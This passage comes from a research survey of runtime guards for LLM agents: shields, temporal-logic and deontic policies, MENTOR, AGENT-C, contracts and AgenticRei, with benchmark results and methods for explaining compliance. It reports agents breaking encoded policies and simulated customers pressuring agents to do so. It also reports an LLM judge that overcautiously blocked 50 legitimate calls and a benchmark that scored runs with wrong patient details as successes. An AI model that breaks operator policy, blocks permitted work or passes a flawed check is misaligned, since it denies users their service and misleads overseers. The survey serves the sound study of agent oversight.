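Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on eight domains from three benchmarks (MANTRA, AgentOrca and SOP-Bench). Each agent attempted every task five times. The table shows the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded. It covers a small commercial model on the four MANTRA domains and an open 8-billion-parameter model on the two AgentOrca domains.

| Domain | Agent | No shield | MENTOR |
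|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 77% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | GPT-5.4 mini | 49% | 63% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 40% |
| Airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 61% |
| Bank | Qwen3 | 37% | 80% |
| Healthcare | Qwen3 | 23% | 92% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, between 3 and 14 percentage points on the MANTRA domains. For open models, MENTOR can also rule out text that would complete an unsafe call while the model is writing it. This helped Llama 3.1, which often ignored written advice on the MANTRA tasks.

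The researchers found that SOP-Bench's scoring ignored the arguments of tool calls. In the patient-registration tasks, 68 per cent of the "successful" runs by unshielded Qwen3 had registered a patient with details that did not match what the agent had looked up. None of the "successful" runs with MENTOR's written advice had this error.

The comparison with other guards tests whether a safety rule need only block forbidden behaviour. AgentSpec, which enforces rules without suggesting alternatives, blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but 5 runs ended with no flight. DynaGuard, which has a language model judge each call, blocked 50 calls in a row in one airline task because it wrongly required confirmation from the user. On the operations tasks, DynaGuard lowered Qwen3's single-attempt success rate from 62 to 34 per cent, while MENTOR raised it to 80 per cent.

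Guidance did not always produce clearly better results. With Qwen3.6, the strongest open model tested, AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR's written advice in single attempts on two of the four MANTRA domains, though the differences were within the margin of error. MENTOR also derives its guidance from temporal formulas and a game, so the failures of the other guards show that an agent needs to know what to do next, but not that it needs deontic logic.

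Further tests, which count a task as successful only if all three attempts succeed, show how much the results depend on the rules and labels. Qwen3 succeeded on 64 per cent of tasks when Claude Opus 5 translated the operations manual, compared with 34 per cent when a Claude Sonnet model did. On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, Qwen3 succeeded on 80 per cent with labels from GPT-4.1, but only 5 per cent when it supplied the labels itself. Without a shield, it had succeeded in all five attempts on 33 per cent of these tasks, so a shield with bad labels was much worse than none. On the retail tasks, it made little difference which model supplied the labels.

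MENTOR also checks only tool calls. If the manual forbids promising a refund, the shield cannot stop the agent from promising one in a message without a tool call.

### Rules about data and contracts

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AGENT-C, which relies less on a language model for labels because its rules can query the tools' own data. For example, a rule can require that before an agent looks up an order, it has identified a user and the shop's database shows that the order belongs to that user. This assumes that developers have written the necessary queries and that no other program changes the data between the check and the lookup.

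A designer writes such rules with terms like "before", "after", "for all" and "exists". AGENT-C translates the rules into first-order logic, where a rule can cover all orders or all users without listing them. Whenever the agent proposes a call, a solver checks whether at least one continuation of the trace would comply with the rules. If none would, the language model has to produce a different call.

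Kamath and colleagues prove that after every tool call AGENT-C allows, the agent can still possibly comply with its rules. This guarantee is weaker than an ordinary shield's, because whether the agent can comply may depend on what the tools return. Suppose an agent that opens an account must later close it, and closing requires a successful identity check. The solver allows the agent to open the account because the check might succeed, but if the check fails, the agent cannot close the account as required.

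They tested AGENT-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Every agent with AGENT-C followed the encoded policy in every run, even when the simulated customer tried to get the agent to break it. The proof makes this likely, so the share of tasks the agents completed while obeying the policy is more informative. For the shop, this share rose from 26 to 53 per cent with Qwen3-32B, from 77 to 80 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 71 to 74 per cent with GPT-5. For the airline, Qwen3-32B completed 39 per cent of tasks with AgentSpec, slightly more than the 36 per cent with AGENT-C, but with AgentSpec it broke the policy in about a fifth of its runs.

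Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, add *contracts* that divide responsibility between the agent and its environment. Each contract contains an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must provide if the assumption holds. Both are LTL formulas on finite traces. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the problem can be attributed to the environment and not to the agent.

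The labels come from fixed tests, such as whether an argument matches a pattern or how often the agent has called a tool, and no language model takes part in the checking. When a call would violate a contract, the system can block it, redirect the agent to a safe alternative or refer the decision to a person. The system also tracks pending duties, reminds the agent of them at the end of the session and records a failure if they remain unfulfilled.

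Xiao and colleagues tested the contracts on 40 SOPBench tasks in each of seven domains, with an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anand and colleagues took their bank and healthcare tasks from the same benchmark, which they call AgentOrca.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
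| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

When a task had ten or more constraints, an agent with the policy in its instructions completed only 18 per cent of the permitted tasks, compared with at least 77 per cent with contracts. With only written instructions, a weaker model blocked far fewer forbidden tasks, but the contracts worked as well with it as with the stronger model.

These results depend on rules that fixed tests can check. For another customer-service benchmark, the contracts covered 37 rules and omitted those that required facts from the database. On a benchmark of unsafe behaviour, the cases the contracts missed depended on the meaning of the agent's actions, not the order of its calls. In both cases, the shield can omit a written rule.

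### Duties, waivers and rules that rank rules

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that companies need an explicitly deontic language for these agents. Their system, AgenticRei, has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and *dispensations*, which release an agent from an obligation. It also has *meta-policies*, rules that determine which of two conflicting rules prevails.

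A payments policy combines these features. The agent must not make high-value payments on its own. The treasury authority named in the policy can permit such a payment, and a meta-policy ranks this permission above the ban. A permitted payment above a legal threshold creates a duty to file a report with the regulator within 15 days. If the other party is legally exempt, a dispensation cancels the duty.

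Before each action, AgenticRei reduces the tool call to an actor, an action and a resource. A reasoning engine outside the language model decides whether to permit it. If the permission carries a duty, the system includes it in the result the agent receives, registers it with a deadline, and escalates the matter if the deadline passes. But the system can only monitor whether the agent fulfils the duty. In the payments policy printed in the paper, the 15-day limit appears only in a comment.

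The prototype took less than 10 milliseconds per decision on a single computer, and the reasoning took less than one millisecond. It only simulated verifying approvals, and the researchers were still working on connecting it to commercial agent software. They measured how fast it made decisions but not how any agent behaved. Their argument relies on examples, whereas MENTOR, AGENT-C and the contracts all have test results.

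### Could temporal logic express the same policies?

Joshi and colleagues claim that widely used policy languages such as Rego and Cedar cannot express most of their examples, because these languages only allow or deny individual actions. They acknowledge that a designer could write a separate rule that checks for an earlier event, but consider this a workaround. LTL over tool calls is a stronger competitor because it is designed to connect events at different times. It can express the conduct that all five of their examples require.

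| Policy | LTL over tool calls | What the labels must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a user record | G ¬(delete ∧ user record) | The type of record |
| After installing software, notify the head of security | G(install → (¬deadline W notified)) | A clock for each installation |
| Export regulated data only with approval from a named authority | G((export ∧ regulated) → approved) | A check on who gave the approval |
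| Never read health information | G ¬(read ∧ health) | A list of what counts as health information |
| Make high-value payments only with approval, and report them unless the other party is exempt | G((pay ∧ high) → approved) and G((pay ∧ reportable ∧ ¬exempt) → (¬deadline W filed)) | A clock, the approval and a list of exempt parties |

The second policy is a duty attached to a permission, and MENTOR's open duties and the contracts' pending duties work in much the same way. The fourth policy shows a convenience of AgenticRei. If AgenticRei's classification states that a treatment plan is a kind of health information, the ban automatically applies to treatment plans. The formula gives the same result if the labelling program uses the same classification.

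Formulas can also handle waivers that depend on changing facts. If the treasury approves a payment while the agent is running, the label "approved" becomes true and the formula already covers the case. The same applies if the other party becomes exempt before the report is due, provided the designer wrote the duty so that a later exemption ends it, as in F(filed ∨ exempt).

A change in the rules is harder to handle. Suppose the regulator unexpectedly waives the report for charities ten days after a payment. In AgenticRei, the operator can add a dispensation for charities and rank it above the duty to report, leaving the other rules as they are. With LTL, somebody has to rewrite the formula for the duty and decide what happens to reports already due.

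Separate contracts make such changes easier, because an operator can replace one without touching the others. But the agent has to satisfy all of them, so a permission in one contract cannot override a ban in another. Xiao and colleagues' system detects conflicts between contracts but does not rank them, so the operator has to write the exception into the ban's formula. Neufeld and colleagues' algorithms could generate new formulas from ranked rules, although the operator would still have to carry over any duties the agent has not yet fulfilled.

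AgenticRei solves only part of the problem. Its rankings are explicit, so a higher authority could control who may change them, but Joshi and colleagues leave open how a department could add rules without overriding those of the company. Their examples also include no contrary-to-duty obligation for the agent. The duties arise from permitted actions, and if the agent misses a deadline, the system alerts somebody. The examples are therefore better evidence for explicit priorities and waivers than for reasoning about violations.

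AgenticRei also refuses every action that no rule permits, whereas an ordinary shield permits whatever it does not forbid. Strong permissions therefore affect what the agent can do. A designer can get the same result in LTL by listing the permitted calls and forbidding all others. Under such a policy, the delivery robot would stay out of the allotments that its operator forgot to mention, but it would also avoid a public footpath that opened last week.

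## Whether an agent can explain its compliance

A robot that stops at the entrance to a new footpath may be following its policy correctly, but a customer waiting for a parcel will want to know why it stopped. Supporters of explicit norms think their approach answers such questions better. Neufeld notes that people who discuss norms for AI stress transparent reasoning, which most machine-learning systems lack. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that an agent must be able to cite its norms, because it can't respond to blame without referring to them.

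People who ask for an explanation may want different things. Suppose the delivery robot is heading to number 12, and the shortest route crosses the garden of number 14. A child in that garden waves the robot in. The operator accepts invitations only from householders, so the robot stays on the pavement. On the way back, a cyclist knocks it into the same garden. The table shows the answers that three designs could support.

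| Question | Shield for G(garden → invited) | Normative supervisor | Policy trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action did the safeguard block? | Turning into the garden | Turning into the garden | None |
| Which rule was responsible? | "In a garden only if invited" | The ban on private gardens | None it can cite; the pavement had a higher estimated value |
| Why did the rule apply although the child waved? | The label "invited" was false | Only a householder's invitation lifts the ban, and a child's wave does not count as one | No answer |
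| What must the robot do after the cyclist knocks it in? | No answer, because the formula is already false | Leave at once and report the entry | No answer, although the robot may leave and report |

The supervisor provides the fullest answers, but a designer can improve the shield's. The designer could use a monitor for the separate formula about leaving and reporting to answer the last question. The designer also has to keep the formulas separate, because a shield computed from twenty formulas at once lists the safe actions but not which formula excluded each unsafe action.

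Even the answer to the first question depends on the type of shield. A post-posed shield receives the agent's proposed action, so its log can show that the robot tried to enter the garden. A preemptive shield's log can show only that entering was unavailable, not whether the robot would have done it.

### Why a harmless-looking action is unsafe

Shields often block actions that break no rule in themselves, so a passenger can't tell from the rule "never go over the edge" why the car has to brake now. Inspecting the shield is little help, since it is usually a large lookup table. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) computed one with 232,216 entries for a simulated three-lane motorway.

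They explain a shield's decisions with three smaller trees:

1. The first sorts situations by risk. In a *safe* situation every action is acceptable, in a *critical* one only some are, and in a *dangerous* one none is, although no breach has happened yet. In an *unsafe* situation the agent has already broken the rule.
2. The second shows which actions the shield allows in the current kind of situation.
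3. The third traces what could follow a blocked action if the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards.

In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. An operator asks why the vehicle is not allowed to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second shows that only braking is safe when the obstacle is less than 5 metres away. The third shows that keeping the same speed would take the vehicle to position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

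For the large motorway shield, the first tree had 57 nodes and the second had about 45 on average, while a single tree for the whole shield had 555. Rieder and colleagues treat smaller trees as more explainable, but they have not yet tested whether people understand them. The method works best when a person supplies useful measures, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

These trees explain physical consequences well. In the garden example, they could show that turning left would put the robot on the lawn in two steps, but this doesn't explain why the child's wave made no difference.

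An agent can also explain a refusal before anyone relies on the agent. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes an inspector who wants to know whether a rover at a nuclear site would obey its safety rules. Without moving the rover, its software tries out an instruction to go to a certain point. The plan fails, and the inspector learns that the point is closer to a storage drum than the rules allow. Inspectors could test each safety rule this way in a simulator before sending the rover into the field.

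### Explanations from temporal-logic rules

An agent can give reasons without deontic logic. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that goes shopping for its owner. The owner wants glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. It has two rules, written in an extension of LTL that can refer to objects. The robot must never leave the shop with anything it has not paid for, and it should leave with as many of the items as possible. The first rule takes priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

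Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, set out how the robot's software answers a question of the form "Why is ψ true of what you did?":

1. It checks whether ψ is true. If the owner asks why the robot bought nothing, the answer is that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether the robot could have made ψ false. If the owner asks why it did not buy everything, the answer is that this was impossible.
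3. Otherwise, it adds "not ψ" as a rule with the highest priority, plans again and compares the new plan with the actual one under the original rules. If the owner asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the answer is that this would have broken a more important rule. Follow-up questions reveal that it would have had to steal the glasses.

This explanation uses only temporal formulas and a ranking to show why one rule prevailed over a competing one. It does not show why the ban on stealing ranks higher. The answer "it was impossible" also omits the reason, that the robot had too little money.

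The software also finds the smallest set of facts that proves a breach. If the delivery robot is in the garden of number 14, two facts about a single moment are enough, namely that it is in a garden and that it has no invitation. Proving that it never reported the entry takes a fact about every moment of the trace. The robot's answers in ordinary language don't yet include this evidence.

Like the planner for the vacuum-cleaning robot, the method needs a complete model of the environment. It also requires that nothing happens by chance. When chance plays a part, there may be many alternative courses of events to compare, and Kasenberg and colleagues say it is unclear how best to explain a violation that resulted from bad luck. The cyclist's collision with the delivery robot would be one such violation.

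In the 2019 study, Kasenberg and colleagues tested the robot's answers by having 89 people read short dialogues. Some dialogues used the system's full answers, some gave only a general statement, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules, and some inserted the formulas into sentences almost unchanged. People who read the full answers rated their understanding of the robot's statements and decision-making higher. They also trusted its ability to obey norms more than people who read the near-literal formulas did. The difference in trust between the full answers and the general statements narrowly missed statistical significance.

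The 2020 paper warns against treating the results as evidence for the explanation algorithm, because the test mainly compared ways of wording the answers. Participants also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict the robot's next action. Still, the results suggest that showing people the formula the robot violated is a poor way to explain the violation.

*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes software that lets users change a robot's rules in conversation. If the user tells the robot that it must not leave the shop, the software adds that rule and counts the robot's earlier departure as a breach. If the user says that it may leave, the software deletes the rule. Users can also test a hypothetical change. For example, if the robot had not been required to bring everything, it would simply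 have left the shop and broken no rule.

Deleting a rule gives the robot only a weak permission. If somebody later asks who allowed it to leave, its list of rules contains no answer. The user must also specify exactly which rule to remove, so "you may enter the garden of number 12" would probably not work as an exception to a general ban on gardens.

### Explanations from deontic proofs

An explanation of how something happened may not justify it. *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (Letia and Groza, 2013) gives the example of a firm that misses a delivery deadline because its own supplier is late. The supplier's lateness explains the delay but does not justify it, while an emergency that forces the firm to hold back the goods could. *What should I do and why?* (Hulstijn and van der Torre, 2023) similarly distinguishes explaining how a system derived a decision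 from justifying the decision.

Deontic proofs are well suited to justification because their premises include norms. In *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent define a minimal explanation as a set of norms and facts that entails a duty or violation and contains nothing unnecessary. For example, a minimal explanation of why a driver must turn on the headlights in fog would leave out a rule about motorway tolls.

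However, a proof can cite the wrong reasons if the logic is unsuitable. One of their examples comes from European data-protection law and has the same structure as Chisholm's case:

- A company must process personal data lawfully.
- If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
- If it has processed them lawfully, its agreement with the customer requires it to keep them.

Suppose a company has processed some data unlawfully, and we want to explain why it must erase them. In Åqvist's systems, a well-known family of deontic logics, the duty to erase doesn't follow from the fact that the processing was unlawful. If that fact is treated as settled and unchangeable, the company has to both erase and keep the data, and this conflict implies a duty to do anything whatever. Some of the resulting "explanations" don't mention the rule about erasing data.

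Ciabattoni and colleagues solve this with an obligation operator that records which fact triggered the duty. For example, the company must erase the data *because the processing was unlawful*. After the collision, the delivery robot similarly needs to explain that it must leave and report because it is in the garden uninvited.

van Berkel and Straßer (2024), in *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*, deal with questions such as "Why must I do this, despite my duty to do that?" In their version of Chisholm's case, Billie stays at home instead of going to help her neighbours. Asked why she must not tell them she is coming, despite her apparent duty to do so, a program would have to defend its answer in four stages:

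1. The program argues that Billie is not going, so the norm for that case forbids her to say she is coming.
2. The questioner argues that she ought to go and therefore ought to tell them, and shows that the two conclusions conflict.
3. The program replies that the duty to go cannot guide her now, because she is not going. Without that duty, the questioner's argument fails.
4. The questioner can object if the program's own two arguments are incompatible. Here they are compatible, so the explanation succeeds.

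Van Berkel and Straßer prove that the program can defend an argument against every objection exactly when the underlying logic accepts it. They did not test the dialogues on people.

The method does not yet give everything the delivery robot needs. In the third stage, the program sets aside Billie's duty to go without showing whether she was excused from it or violated it. Van Berkel and Straßer list how to show such differences as an open problem. Their system also has no explicit permissions or rankings of norms, so it could not explain how a householder's invitation lifts the ban on gardens.

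New facts can also overturn an explanation. "The light is red" explains why a car may not turn right, but it stops being a valid explanation if we add that the turn is safe. In *Stable Normative Explanations*, Governatori and colleagues study explanations that remain valid when new facts are added. Under the traffic rules described earlier, "the light is red and a cyclist is less than a metre away" would be stable, because the only exception requires the turn to be safe, and the cyclist makes it unsafe.

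*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) presents proofs as justifications, and uses them to determine an agent's duties and whether the agent can still fulfil all of them. It acknowledges that finding a proof may take too long for an agent that has to act quickly. Such an agent could act on a faster check and produce the proof afterwards.

### What a proof leaves unexplained

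The normative supervisor's proof explains only the supervisor's verdict. In the red-light example, it shows why the car may turn right or wait. If the car waits, the proof does not explain why it didn't turn, because that choice came from the values the agent had learned. The same is true of a shield, so Rieder and colleagues claim to explain only the safety part of an agent's behaviour.

A policy trained with penalties poses a bigger problem. Suppose the delivery robot stays on the pavement. A theorem prover can justify this by showing that it complies with the ban on gardens. But the proof would be the same if the robot had chosen the pavement because its wheels slip on grass, so presenting the proof as the robot's reason would be misleading.

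Kasenberg and Scheutz similarly criticize reward-based policies for not explicitly representing norms. Their remedy uses weighted LTL formulas without deontic operators. Other designs can partly explain an agent's compliance. The violation specifications used in training can keep running as monitors that log any norm the robot breaks. With ordered restraining bolts, an engineer could use the separate estimates for each norm to see that the robot expected the short cut to involve a trespass, and to work out how much the penalty affected its choice.

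### What the records need to contain

People may ask about an agent's conduct months later, and the answer will depend on what the system stored. For every decision, AgenticRei, a policy system for software agents, records the rule that matched, how long the decision took and who issued the credentials the agent presented. It also stores a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the policy files. Joshi and colleagues include it so that investigators can establish which rules were in force. If a company had raised the limit for payments without approval, for instance, investigators could use the hash to tell whether a disputed payment came before or after the change. They would still need a saved copy of the old files, because nobody can reconstruct the files from a hash.

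The record contains the names of attributes but not their values. An investigator might therefore learn which permission applied to a payment and that the treasury had issued a credential, but not how large the payment was. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a decision in full would require storing the facts about the request that the system evaluated. The log is also not designed to reveal tampering. Proof that an agent has fulfilled a duty is missing too. They hope to provide it with signed receipts, such as one from the regulator for a report.

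*AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for AI agents on a user's own computer, logs proposed actions, decisions, approvals and outcomes. *ShieldAgent* (2025) produces a verdict, a list of broken rules and a written explanation. According to Joshi and colleagues, it represents its rules as LTL constraints. An ordinary shield could also store the formula, its version and the value of every label at each step. Anyone could then rerun the trace through the automaton and get the same verdict. However, the second check would repeat any error in the labels, such as a camera mistaking a lawn for pavement.

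A table linking each formula to the clauses behind it can make such a record useful to people who do not read LTL. For the robot, the entry for G(garden → invited) would list the ban on private gardens and the permission for invited visits. That is probably enough for a customer who wants to know why the parcel is late or an auditor counting breaches of each clause.

The table is less helpful when a formula combines several norms. In the merchant game, for example, a list of the norms behind the ban on picking up a second piece of wood does not show how they lead to the ban. But a designer could save the theorem prover's derivation and attach it to the formula. A shield could then give the reason for a ban, including why no exception applied, without running the prover while the agent acts. The designer would have to replace the derivations whenever the norms change.
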